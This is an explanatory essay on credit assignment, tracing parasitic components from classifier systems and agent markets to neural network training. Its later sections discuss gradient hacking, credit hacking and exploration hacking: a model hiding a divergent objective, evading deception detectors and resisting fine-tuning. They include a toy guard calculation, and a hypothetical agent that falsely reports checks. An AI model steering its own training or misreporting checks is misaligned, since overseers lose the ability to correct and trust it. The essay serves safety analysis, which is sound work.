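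These over-general rules differ from Holland's parasites because ZCS has no message list, so a rule can't attract payments by posting another rule's message. ZCS also divides rewards equally among all the rules that proposed the chosen action, but it chooses actions by the combined strength of the rules behind them. Two rules of strength 500 that both propose opening the door would together beat a rival of strength 600. The equal split that ruined the opener would therefore do no damage in ZCS, so the breakdowns that Cliff and Ross saw must have had another cause. Their experiment shows that misdirected credit can wreck a classifier system, but it doesn't show that parasites wrecked Holland's.

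The split in the field is more simply explained by how the two approaches began than by a reaction to parasites. Kenneth De Jong, a founder of the Pittsburgh approach, described its origins in *On Using Genetic Algorithms to Search Program Spaces*, a paper in *Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (edited by Grefenstette, 1987). He wrote that for readers of Holland's 1975 book on genetic algorithms, the natural step was to breed whole sets of rules. He and his students at the University of Pittsburgh did so while Holland, in Michigan, was developing classifier systems as a model of cognition. In De Jong's account, the two approaches grew up side by side, and their supporters argued amicably about their merits. The dates fit this account better, since Stephen Smith, one of those students, had described a Pittsburgh-style learner by 1980, five years before Holland's paper on the bucket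 brigade described its parasite.

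## Do stricter payment rules stop parasites?

The echo, the lamp rule and Westerdale's rule h depend on different features of the bucket brigade. The echo works only if several suppliers share one bid. The lamp rule works only if every active rule receives the payoff, and h works only if a customer pays the same amount whatever state it inherits. Later designers changed these features, but most of their repairs fixed one weakness and left another.

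### One score for a whole rule set

The Pittsburgh approach scores whole rule sets, so an echo has no payments to divert from the opener. A set that sends the robot to the charger worth 60 scores 60 and loses to a set that scores 100.

Selection doesn't remove a harmless echo, though, because the set scores 100 with or without it. A designer can subtract a small penalty for every rule so that the shorter set scores higher, but selection then also removes any rule that contributes less than the penalty.

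A single score also gives little guidance on which rules to change. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) indicates how much this can hurt performance. It compared a market of small programs, which rewarded each program separately, with genetic programming, which breeds and scores whole programs. Both methods used the same programming language and had to copy a stack of coloured blocks. The best genetic program solved 70% of puzzles with three-block stacks and 30% with four-block stacks, while the market solved puzzles with stacks of about 50 blocks. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though genetic programming isn't a Pittsburgh classifier system and the market's inventors ran the comparison themselves.

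### Credit for accurate predictions

Wilson's XCS, a classifier system published in 1995, still credits rules individually but bases that credit on accuracy instead of the size of the payoff. Each rule predicts the payoff it will receive and keeps a running average of its errors, and the genetic algorithm favors accurate rules as parents. A rule that accurately predicts a small payoff therefore has more offspring than one with a large but unpredictable payoff.

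XCS lowers the fitness of rules that predict their reward inaccurately, which deals with the over-general rules that Cliff and Ross blamed for the breakdowns in ZCS. Suppose a rule for moving left earns 1000 next to the food and 200 in a distant cell, and it runs equally often in both. Its average is 600, so in a system based on strength it beats a correct rule worth 500 in the distant cell. In XCS, its prediction of 600 is wrong by 400 every time, so its fitness falls and XCS gives its prediction little weight when choosing an action.

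Selecting for accuracy would also undermine Westerdale's h. Its customer b earns 10 after d and nothing after h, so a prediction of 5 is wrong every time. Selection would favour versions of b that run in only one of these situations, provided that the rules' conditions can distinguish the two. The version that runs after h would earn nothing, so it would have nothing to pass back to h.

But a parasite that receives steady payments is also easy to predict accurately. XCS has no message list, so the echo could not arise there in its original form. If Holland's system chose parents by accuracy, however, the echo would do well, because it receives exactly 50 every time the walker runs. The lamp rule's payment of 50 would be just as predictable.

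### Credit that no rule can create

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's system could also create credit out of nothing. When a rule went bankrupt, the system replaced it with a new one that had fresh starting money. Suppose five useless new rules arrive in every 100 runs, each with 100 units, and spend it all on bids. A rule whose messages happen to attract those bids collects 500 units, or 5 per run, even if the environment never gives any reward.

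Jürgen Schmidhuber closed this gap in 1987 with a family of designs called PSALMs (Prototypical Self-referential Associating Learning Mechanisms). Agents bid for the right to act. They could also build new agents, modify existing ones and transfer credit, because Schmidhuber wanted the system to learn for itself how to assign credit. Total credit changed only when the environment gave a reward or agents consumed credit.

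Baum and Durdanovic later saw such a law broken more than once, when bugs in their code created money. Each time, the agents came to exploit the bug and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. In a passage that Somers (2010) quotes in *Compuchemical Economies*, Baum wrote that "an evolutionary program will always discover any loophole to earn money more simply." Draining money too quickly through taxes was also harmful, and the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

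Conserving credit fixes the total but not how it is divided. When the opener and the echo split the walker's bid, the total is unchanged, but half goes to the wrong rule. Kwee and colleagues note that agents in PSALMs could take money from one another and use it for a while without helping the system.

### One owner at a time

Eric Baum's answer was to add property rights. His 1996 paper, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, introduced the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. The machine auctions the whole world to one agent at a time, and only the owner may act on it.

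In the version Baum and Durdanovic tested, each agent was a small program with its own wealth. At every auction, each agent ran on a simulated copy of the world and estimated the value of the result. It bid that estimate, or all its wealth if it had less. The highest bidder paid the previous owner, carried out its actions, and kept any reward from the environment. It received the winning bid from the next auction. An owner could refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which cost it nothing because it paid itself.

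Under these rules, the echo can't take half the opener's income. The walker pays only the last owner, so the echo has to buy the world from the opener before selling it to the walker. If the walker will pay 100, the opener can demand 100 too. The lamp rule loses its share because the payoff goes only to the current owner. Even h may earn nothing, since b can bid 10 for the state that d leaves and nothing for the state that h leaves.

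Rich agents created mutated copies of themselves, gave each copy its starting capital, and took about a tenth of its profits. The system removed any agent whose wealth fell below its starting capital. Baum claimed that new agents could enter this market only if they had greater expected value than their direct competitors.

Baum and Durdanovic listed EURISKO among the systems that do not enforce property rights. H59's behavior is consistent with this, since it collected credit for conjectures that weren't its own. In one version of their own machine, some agents had a job similar to that of EURISKO's heuristics. These agents only created other agents, and earned part of their descendants' profits. The system itself recorded who had created whom. After a week, this version performed 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced the creators' offspring with random mutants. But the creators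 used so much computing time that it did no better overall than the simpler machine.

### The profit of an owner that does nothing

Whether property rights keep out parasites depends on what an agent can earn by buying the world, leaving it alone and selling it again. An agent's profit from one turn is:

profit = reward + next bid − own bid − tax

Before tax, the profit of an idle owner that earns no reward is the next winning bid minus its own bid. To win the auction, it must at least match the highest rival bid. If nothing changes, its rivals bid the same amounts again, so it cannot sell the world for more than it paid. It can keep the world by winning again, but then it only pays itself. At best it breaks even before tax, so it loses money after tax.

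The result changes if something raises the next bid, or if the idle agent can win without making the highest bid. In the examples below, the highest rival bid at the first auction is 60.

| What happens | Idle owner's bid | Next winning bid | Profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 61 | 60 | −1 |
| A newcomer prices the state at 80 | 61 | 80 | +19 |
| The world improves by itself | 61 | 100 | +39 |
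| An agent with a fixed bid of 80 becomes eligible | 61 | 80 | +19 |
| Chance decides who wins the first auction | 10 | 60 | +50 |

If the newcomer has overpriced the state, it loses money and eventually disappears, so the idle owner needs a supply of similar newcomers. In the Hayek machine, the newcomers' money comes from the successful agents that created them. If the newcomer's price is right and the others had underpriced the state, the idle owner takes 19 that the previous owner could have earned by waiting.

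Profit from an outside change is sometimes deserved. For example, a robot waiting for a lift is right to stand still. If several agents can see that the lift is coming, they bid up the price of waiting until little profit remains.

A fixed bid causes a more lasting problem. An agent that bids 80 whenever it is eligible pays the same for a badly prepared state as for a well-prepared one. An idle owner can therefore keep selling to that agent as long as it earns enough on its good purchases to cover the bad ones.

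The last row describes an auction that picks the winner at random, with odds in proportion to the bids. The idle agent bids 10 against a bid of 60, so it wins one auction in seven. When it wins, it pays 10 and later sells for 60. Random selection helped the opener recover in Holland's system, but in Baum's system it forces an owner to sell the world for less than the owner's own valuation.

Baum and Durdanovic tested this kind of auction with everything else unchanged, and the system never solved puzzles with stacks of more than six blocks. They took this as evidence for property rights, but the system may also have failed because the best agent rarely won. If 1000 agents make similar bids, the best one wins only about one auction in 1000, so a solution that needs a long series of good moves would fail even if none of the agents were idle.

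### How far the Hayek machine got

Each Blocks World puzzle had four stacks. The first was a template that no agent could move, and the other three held the same coloured blocks in a jumble. Agents had to copy the template onto the second stack, moving one block at a time, and then declare the puzzle finished. They received a reward only if the copy was complete.

The best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block templates in three colours. Hundreds of agents acted in turn, each making tens of moves. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks, about 1000 "stackers" offered different ways to add correct ones, and "closers" declared the puzzle finished. Baum and Durdanovic contrast these sequences with classifier systems, which rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable.

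Long chains of auctions are good evidence that parasites took little. If parasites had taken 1% of each payment, an agent 300 auctions before the reward would have received only about 5% of it, too little to support accurate bids that early in the chain.

The 200-block result depended on a function, NumCorrect, that Baum and Durdanovic gave the agents. It counted how many blocks were already correct from the bottom up. Agents could base their bids on this count, which made it much easier to estimate a state's value. Without NumCorrect, the system solved puzzles of about 50 blocks. In other runs, an extra instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code helped the agents evolve an exact version of NumCorrect. But their version ran slowly, and after a week these runs reliably solved only 20-block puzzles. A neural network trained by a standard method solved puzzles of up to four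 blocks without NumCorrect and up to eight with it.

The market was less successful on other puzzles. On Rubik's cube, it improved for a few days and then stopped, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation. In Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle with 40 set problems, the best run solved nine complete problems at once, while genetic programming solved none. These limits concern the search for useful agents, since a payment rule only rewards agents that the search has already found.

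Baum and Durdanovic did not report removing agents one by one, so nobody knows how many of the surviving agents were useless. An agent that lost every auction paid only a small fixed sum to its creator and a tax of one millionth of a unit per instruction. A new agent that made no profit would soon fall below its starting capital and disappear, but one that had once done well could survive on its past profits for a long time.

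### A reimplementation that stalled

Baum and Durdanovic reported that their system was largely robust to changes in its settings. But in 2001, Kwee and colleagues found a later version, Hayek4, hard to reproduce and wrote that making it stable "still seems to remain an art". Its inventors had said Hayek4 could learn to solve Blocks World puzzles of any size, but the rebuilt system typically learned to build stacks of five blocks and then made no further progress.

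Kwee and colleagues also installed by hand the five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had published as a general solution. This team reached stacks of 20 within 800 puzzles and 30 within 1000, so the payments could support a good solution once it existed. Progress slowed sharply when they let the agents have children, even without mutation. They suspected that the newcomers disrupted the team, because each automatically bid slightly more than the established agents and so won its auctions.

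Kwee and colleagues did not replicate the original experiment exactly. They allowed only one rule per agent, paid a fixed reward of 100 regardless of puzzle size, and added another learning method to speed up the bids. Their failure therefore doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that having one owner at a time and conserving payments aren't enough to make a market stable.

In the second experiment, agents had to find food in a small maze with a starting point on each side. Two cells in the maze looked identical, but the correct move was east in the left one and west in the right one. The agents could tell them apart only by using one bit of memory. The population grew to 1000 or more, then shrank to eight agents that solved the maze.

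One of the eight agents set the memory to 1 at the start if it was 0. This was useful on the right side, where a 1 told later agents to go west. On the left side, the initial 0 was already correct. But the agent that made the first move north was badly specialized and ran only if the memory was 1. So the memory-setting agent changed the 0 to 1, the second agent moved north, and a third changed the 1 back to 0. The team took six actions when four would have been enough. Neither change would have been necessary on the left side if the north-moving agent had ignored the memory, as the agent that moved south onto the food did.

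The memory-setting agent would count as essential under a removal test, even on the left. None of the other seven agents could act at the start with a memory of 0, so without it the team would lose the whole reward of 100. Its contribution is real, but on the left it works around another agent's defect.

The market's payments did little to correct this. All the bids had settled at 100, so the memory-setting agent bought and sold the world for 100. It took no profit from the others, so it wasn't a parasite. But the reward did not shrink with each extra step, so the two wasted actions cost only a small tax on computing time.

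### An equilibrium with known values

In Baum's auction, the winner pays its own bid, so an agent can gain by bidding less than its estimate of what the world is worth. Chang and colleagues removed this incentive in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent then can't gain by bidding anything other than its true value, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays.

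If the winner pays only the second-highest bid, an agent far better than its rivals would pay the previous owner too little. Chang and colleagues therefore gave every agent a clone. An agent and its clone bid the same amount, so the second-highest bid equals the highest and the previous owner receives the full value.

They showed that the best policy for the whole system is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. An idle owner cannot profit here, because it pays the full value of the state and can only sell the same state for the same price. If later rewards count for less than immediate ones, it makes a loss.

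The result assumes that each agent knows what winning is worth to it, including the price it will get when it sells. This rules out the mispriced states that idle owners need. Chang and colleagues then dropped the assumption and let the agents learn their values from experience, but learning is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium also means only that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so a group could still gain by acting together.

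### Bucket-brigade payments among language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) applied these payments to language-model agents in *Economy of Minds*. All the agents in a population use the same fixed model and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has one prompt for deciding whether to wake up in the current situation and another with instructions for what to do. The highest bidder among the awake agents acts, pays its bid to the previous winner and receives any reward.

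A new agent bids slightly more than its best competitor the first time it wakes, so that it wins at least one auction, and it keeps that bid for life. Qi and colleagues found that these fixed bids worked better than bids written by the language model, equal bids, or bids in proportion to wealth, as in Holland's system. Agents also pay regular rent, and the system replaces those that run out of money with variations on the richest agent or corrected versions of failed ones.

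The design partly fixes the problem that newcomers' starting money caused in Holland's system. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system removes it, restores the other agents' earlier wealth and runs the task again. The others therefore can't keep what the bankrupt agent paid them during that attempt. But unlike the Hayek machine, the published algorithm does not charge parents for their children's starting wealth.

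Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up close to what the best available agent can earn there. The proof assumes that payoffs are stable and that good newcomers keep arriving. They also prove that the market eventually removes "malicious" agents, which they define as agents that bid more than they can expect to earn. A successful parasite earns more than it bids, so this guarantee does not cover it.

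A hypothetical team shows how such a parasite could last. A verifier checks a solution and bids 12. An answerer then submits the solution, with a fixed bid of 20 and a reward of 40 for a correct answer. When the verifier does the checking, 80% of the answers are correct, so the answerer earns 32 on average, a profit of 12. Then an "approver" joins and writes that the solution looks right without checking it. As a newcomer, it bids 12.1 and beats the verifier. Its message triggers the answerer, which pays it 20. Only 70% of the answers are now correct, but the answerer still earns 28 on average, a profit of 8. The approver makes 7.9 each time, while the verifier wins no more auctions and eventually goes bankrupt from paying rent.

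The market doesn't reward the verifier more than the approver, because the answerer pays 20 to either one. A new answerer that woke only after a real check could afford to bid up to 32, which would make checking more profitable than approving. Such an answerer might appear if enough newcomers enter the market. Until then, the approver and the answerer that doesn't require a check both profit. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a colluding group can survive, and even form a monopoly, if it does not lose money as a whole. They also show that payments can match an agent's marginal contribution, but only if the next bid reflects the true value of the work so far, which it doesn't in this example.

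The reported gains are large but vary between runs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a population based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run after training on 100 problems, but its average across runs was 43.9%. A single agent with the same model and no limit on its role scored 51.9%, which is above the population's average.

Tests that removed parts of the design suggest that the auction mattered less than the supply of new agents. On a set of 20 financial research tasks, the full system averaged 52.5%. Without the auction it averaged 48.0%, a difference of less than one task. The average fell to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed agents, and to 33.5% without copies of successful ones. On MATH, multiplying the rent by ten lowered the average only from 43.9% to 41.8%.

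Rent removes some unproductive agents. In a chip-design task, two descendants of an agent that summarized earlier attempts failed to earn back their rent and went bankrupt. Teams could also drop steps they no longer needed. An early physics problem took ten turns by agents in five roles, including three checks by verifiers. In a later problem on protein purification, only three of the 14 agents acted, because the reasoning agent had learned to check its own work. The others stayed out because their prompts specified when to wake, so this reduction came from the language model's judgement as well as the payments.

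None of this measures parasitism. Rent works against agents that earn nothing, but the approver earns enough to pay it. Qi and colleagues report agents' wealth but do not compare it with how the team would score without each agent. Removing each agent in turn would show whether the richest agents were also the most useful. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the populations contained only 10 to 17 agents and that the system freezes them before the final evaluation, so this test would take at most 17 more evaluations per population.

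John reports that Su wants future agents to judge which market rules help or hinder them and to propose changes. Agents that profit from a loophole could then propose keeping it, which would recreate the problem EURISKO had with editable safeguards.

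## Can part of a neural network capture credit during gradient descent?

In a bucket brigade or a market, the messages components post and the bids they make influence who gets paid. A neural network has no such payments. It consists of simple units joined by weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit's output affects the next. The training program runs the network on an example, calculates the loss, and works out how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower it. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

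Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate all the slopes at once. It starts at the output and works backwards with the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the effects along a path. Suppose a weight w feeds an input x into a hidden unit, so that the unit's output is h = w × x, and another weight v carries h to the final output, y = v × h. Then:

slope for w = (slope for y) × v × x

The slope for y is how much the loss changes when the output changes, and v is how much the output changes when the hidden unit does. If v is 0, the slope for w is also 0, however active the hidden unit is.

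Demski writes in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that backpropagation is "essentially the correct version" of what the bucket brigade attempted, because it turns feedback on the whole system into sound feedback for each part. In Holland's robot, the walker gave credit to every rule that posted "door ready", so the echo received as much as the opener. Backpropagation would scale the echo's credit by its effect on the result, which is zero. It also doesn't divide a fixed amount of credit, so an extra component does not automatically reduce what the others receive. A program outside the network calculates the slopes, so no unit can add its name to a list as H59 did.

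A slope measures the effect of a small change to a weight, while a marginal contribution measures the effect of removing it. An indispensable weight can have a slope of zero because it already has its best value. Gradient descent then leaves the weight unchanged, whereas a rule in Holland's system has to earn back its bid every time it runs to keep its strength.

### A latecomer in a network that already works

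The smallest example has two adjustable parts, a and b, whose outputs add up:

y = a + b

Suppose a network's output y is the sum of two parts, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(y − 1)². The slope of the loss is y − 1 for both parts, so gradient descent always moves them by the same amount and stops when they add up to 1. Their final values therefore depend on their starting values.

| Starting a | Starting b | Error at the start | Final a | Final b |
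|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

If a is already 1 when b arrives, the error is zero and b gains nothing, whereas the late parasite in the bucket brigade took half the opener's income in the same position. Under gradient descent, b can take only half of the remaining error. In the third row, a had reached 0.6, so b gains 0.2 of the missing 0.4.

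The last row is less reassuring because the network ends up needing b to get the right answer. The new part, b, starts at 0.3 and makes the output too high. Gradient descent corrects this by lowering both parts equally, so the useful part falls from 1 to 0.85. But b does not gain from this, since its own value also falls, by half.

Animals show a similar effect, according to a comment on Richard Ngo's *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022), a post about how models might influence their own training. In what psychologists call blocking, an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

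### Parts with no effect on the output

A part that has no effect on the output gets no gradient, so gradient descent does not reinforce it for other parts' successes, but does not remove it either.

Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. In *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, Fiora Starlight (2026) explains that such a unit blocks the gradient while it is off, so training changes neither the weights leading into it nor anything further back along that path. A unit that stays off for every example therefore keeps its weights indefinitely, although some newer designs let a tiny gradient through.

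Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the gradient is. If the fraction is 0.0001, a weight that receives no gradient halves about every 6,900 steps and is below 1% of its original size after 50,000. Useful weights shrink too, but the loss rises as they do, so the gradient pushes them back up.

Suppose an active unit with output h connects to the final output through a weight v that happens to be 0, so the unit has no effect. The weights leading into the unit have zero gradient, but the gradient for v is the error times h. If the final output tends to be too low whenever the unit is active, v grows and the unit starts to help. If the unit's activity is unrelated to the error, the updates to v cancel over many examples. They may not cancel in a small training set, because gradient descent treats a chance correlation the same as a real one. The unit then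 gains influence by lowering the training loss, although it doesn't improve the output on new examples.

### An action that makes no difference

So far, the training program has known the right answer. When a network chooses actions, the program usually sees only the reward for the action the network took, and nothing about what the alternatives would have earned. Policy gradient training works with this limited information:

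change = learning rate × reward × slope of log(probability of the chosen action)

Take the announcer in the quiz program, which prints line A with probability p and line B with probability 1 − p. Suppose a single adjustable number θ sets the probability through the usual S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the log probability is then 1 − p after line A and −p after line B. If the average reward is R whichever line the announcer prints, the expected change, leaving out the learning rate, is:

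p × R × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × R × p = 0

If p is 0.8, for example, line A raises θ by 0.2R on 80% of questions and line B lowers it by 0.8R on the other 20%. Averaged over all questions, the increase and the decrease are both 0.16R, so they cancel.

The same holds for any number of actions. A probability times the slope of its logarithm equals the slope of the probability. The expected change is therefore R times the sum of the slopes of all the probabilities. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0.

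Individual samples still change θ at random. If the program gets 90% of its answers right and earns a reward of 1 for each, a single question can move θ by +0.2 or −0.8, and the variance of the update is 0.144. Subtracting the average reward of 0.9 first cuts the variance to 0.0144 and leaves the expected change at zero. θ still drifts, though, and the updates get smaller on average as one line comes to dominate, so chance alone can leave an announcer printing the same line almost every time. Someone who inspected the trained program might assume that the line had been useful.

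Demski compares this with paying a chief executive a share of the company's profit without knowing whether the executive's decisions produced it. Some bad decisions will earn a bonus, but good ones will earn more over enough quarters. This works only if similar situations keep recurring, so that the errors can average out.

### Text from a different source

The cancellation depends on one more condition, which is that the samples come from the policy that the program is training. Suppose the announcer currently chooses each line half the time, but a designer trains it to imitate a set of successful transcripts from another system, and 90% of these contain line A. The average push is now:

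0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4

Line A gains steadily until the announcer also prints it 90% of the time. The line had no effect on success in the original system. It spread because it appeared in transcripts that succeeded for other reasons.

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment with this structure. The training examples contained only acceptable answers, so every label was correct, but the accompanying reasoning often focused on passing the tests. The experimenters took the text from one context and trained models on it in another. Every base model they tried cheated more often after this training than after standard training. The post presents this as support for the view that reward reinforces the computations that came before it.

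The experiment is good evidence that a pattern can spread by accompanying success. But it does not contradict the zero-update result, because text produced in a different context no longer matches the model's own choices. The reasoning was also not necessarily useless, since thinking about the tests may well have helped the models write answers that passed them.

### A critic that a component can influence

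Many training methods reduce noise with a critic, a separate network that predicts how much reward is still to come. As Demski notes, a perfect critic would solve credit assignment. An action would deserve credit if it raised the expected reward and blame if it lowered it. But a learned critic makes mistakes, and a component may be able to cause them.

Suppose a critic reads the quiz program's log and correctly estimates a 0.6 chance of a right answer. The announcer then writes "source checked", although no source was checked, and the estimate rises to 0.8. If credit is the change in the estimate, the announcer receives +0.2. The answer is still right only 60% of the time, so the step that submits it receives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average. The announcer's gain equals the next step's average loss, much as the echo gained at the expense of the opener.

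The announcer's gain shrinks as the critic learns from the results. If the critic's error falls by a tenth each time, the announcer collects 0.2, then 0.18, then 0.162, and never more than 2 in total. To keep earning, it needs either a steady supply of new phrases or a critic that can't distinguish empty phrases from honest ones. Suppose half of all "source checked" messages follow a real check, which raises the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.8. A critic that sees only the message will settle on 0.7 for both kinds. Every empty message then earns 0.1 as long as the mixture lasts, and every real check earns 0.1 instead of the 0.2 it adds. Westerdale's rule h took credit from rule d in the same way.

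The program can prevent this by changing the formula for credit to the final reward minus the estimate from before the component acted. The announcer cannot change an earlier estimate, so its average credit is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. This formula is noisier because the final reward includes the luck of every later step, so many methods mix the two formulas. GRPO has no critic, so components have no such estimate to influence.

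Ngo expects critics to make manipulation harder overall. A model may have information the training method lacks about which of its actions earned a reward, and could use it to shift credit by performing an action earlier or later in a run. Ngo thinks this is easier against REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method, than against methods with a critic. That seems right if the critic estimates the value of states accurately, but an inaccurate critic gives components something new to exploit.

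### Experts that learn because the router chose them

Some large language models contain groups of subnetworks called experts. For each piece of text, a router scores the experts and sends the text to the one or few with the highest scores. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation because most of the network is idle at any moment. But an expert that does not run has no effect on the output, so it gets no gradient and learns nothing from that example.

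Suppose a router chooses between two untrained experts. Expert A has an error of 1.0 and expert B a slightly better 0.9, but the router's random starting scores rank A higher. If each example reduces the chosen expert's error by 10%, A overtakes B after two examples, and its error is 0.12 after twenty. B's error is still 0.9 because it received no training, so A, initially the worse choice, is now the better one.

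By this point A does contribute, since removing it would raise the error from 0.12 to 0.9. A's credit is therefore in line with its contribution to the present network, and calling this hijacking would stretch the word. But the removal test can't show how well B would have performed with the same training. If B could have reached an error of 0.05, the network has missed an improvement that no measurement of its current parts will reveal. Holland's opener was similarly stuck once a rival always outbid it.

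In the usual design, the router reads the text before the experts process it, so A's output can't affect whether the router picks A for that text. Ben-Gal and Tong found the same protection in teams of agents. The router's scores also receive a gradient through the expert it chose, so an expert that makes the output worse tends to lose its place. A mediocre expert is more likely to keep its place, because the training program never calculates what the other experts would have produced.

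Designers commonly add random noise to the scores used to choose experts, so that every expert gets some training, or add a penalty for using the experts unevenly. The penalty's drawback is that it sends inputs to weak experts whether or not they improve.

### Could a model steer its own updates?

Unlike these routes, gradient hacking would require a model to understand its training. The model would deliberately behave so that gradient descent changes it in a direction it chooses. Evan Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) introduced the idea with a "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Hubinger was concerned that such a network might pursue a different objective from the one its developers intended, and hide this to avoid correction.

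Such a network could check whether its objective was still intact and fail badly if it was not. Any update that altered the objective would raise the loss, so gradient descent would not change it. Hubinger concedes that gradient descent would probably remove the check if the network ever failed because of it, and writes that "the trick is never to actually get there." The network would only need to create a ridge in the loss surface, without moving the surface's lowest points.

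In one of Hubinger's scenarios, tools for detecting deceptive thinking take so many resources to run that developers use them only once, after training. A network with this information could steer training towards a version of itself that behaved the same way out of habit, without deceptive thinking. Hubinger proposes running the tools throughout training, which requires tools that use few resources. One of Hubinger's collaborators, reviewing *Gradient hacking*, judged the problem important but complained that the post gave too little detail to settle whether it could happen.

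A small calculation makes the dispute more concrete. Let g be the network's objective setting, which starts at 0, while training favours 1. Let k be the strength of a guard that worsens performance as g moves away from 0:

loss = ½(g − 1)² + ½kg²

At g = 0, the slope for g is −1 whatever k is, so the guard does not stop gradient descent from starting to move the objective. The guard acts only once g has moved, and with k = 9 it holds g at about 0.1. Gradient descent also keeps weakening the guard, because the slope for k is ½g², which is positive whenever g is not 0.

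This takes surprisingly long. With a learning rate of 0.1, and k unable to fall below 0, g is still only 0.13 after 3,300 steps and 0.21 after 6,000. Then the guard fails, and g climbs from 0.43 at step 6,600 to 0.98 at step 6,700. Without the guard, g would have reached 0.98 in about 40 steps. A short training run could therefore end before the guard fails. The guard also holds the loss near 0.45, when 0 is possible. Gradient descent would never have produced the guard, because the slope for k is never negative. A guard would have to arise from something else, such as a habit of careful checking that had been useful elsewhere.

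### The case that gradient hacking is extremely difficult

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from an AI safety company, argues that people underestimate gradient descent because they think of it as something like evolution. In its ideal form, gradient descent adjusts every weight at the same time, each according to its own slope. If a hostile subnetwork makes another part of the network produce a wrong output, training damages the subnetwork's internals, disrupts its inputs, weakens its outputs, makes the other part less sensitive to the subnetwork, and reduces that part's influence on the result. The subnetwork can't shield any of these connections.

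A subnetwork can't protect itself through past usefulness or threats either. Gradient descent doesn't reward it for having lowered the loss earlier in training. Threatening to fail if changed doesn't work because the gradient reflects only the effect of an infinitesimal change, not a sudden rise in loss a short distance away. Training takes a step that triggers the failure, the loss jumps, and later updates remove the cause. This is a strong reply to the simplest form of Hubinger's check, in which failure begins only beyond a threshold. Weaker search methods that accept any improvement, such as genetic algorithms or the one applied to Holland's rules, leave more room for a component to do harm in one place and make up for it in another.

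Real training falls short of the ideal, as Conjecture acknowledges. Training programs usually cap very large updates, so a subnetwork with huge weights might take many steps to change. If each step could move a weight of 1,000 by at most 0.01, halving it would take at least 50,000 steps. Some networks are designed to block gradients at certain points. Gradient descent also makes slow progress in badly shaped regions of the loss surface, and the guard in the calculation above survives for thousands of steps in one of them. Developers can look for most of these weaknesses without understanding what the network is computing.

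Updates averaged over a batch of examples are harder to monitor. A subnetwork might raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, so that the average update to its weights is zero. But the cancellation would have to work for every weight, because each has its own slope.

Ngo takes a position between Hubinger and Conjecture. Ngo doubts that a model could create new points in the loss landscape where training would settle, because such points are rare in a network with so many weights. But a model might still influence the path of its training for a while, particularly if it decided to do so through general reasoning that training changes only slowly. The effect might last until deployment. Ngo now uses "credit hacking" as the umbrella term for such strategies, including cases where several agents agree on which of them will receive the reward in each episode.

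### What people have tried

Several people have tried to build a gradient hacker by hand. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes a long discussion in which members of the open research group found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. The post from Conjecture also followed a series of failed attempts, and its author acknowledges that they may have failed for lack of imagination.

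The best recent evidence is indirect. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) considers supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on correct answers to find out what it can do. A model that wanted to hide an ability would have to resist this training. Tamper-resistance researchers have tried to deliberately build the same kind of resistance, so that users can't remove the safety features from a published model. One of their methods, TAR, repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model's weights to withstand them. Yet several hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning consistently undo the protection.

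The post argues that a gradient hacker would have a harder task than the researchers, because it could act only through its own outputs and internal activity, while they control the weights, the data and the training method. So if they can't find weights that resist fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either. The argument is sound but limited, because current tamper-resistance methods may be poor, and most of them start after the main training is over. Removing dangerous material from the original training data has produced much more durable protection, though the post reasonably objects that a model couldn't do this to itself.

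Reinforcement learning gives a model more influence over its training, because its actions produce the data it learns from. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted reinforcement learning by avoiding actions that would have earned high rewards. They distinguish this from gradient hacking because it changes the training data but not the update rule.

Starlight proposes a gentler version of the same influence. Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, often explained its ethical motives at length. Starlight hypothesizes that when training rewarded these answers, it strengthened the circuits that produced the moral language, and that this made the model's good behaviour more robust. Circuits that were inactive while the model wrote those answers would have received little or no gradient, even if they could have produced the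 same words.

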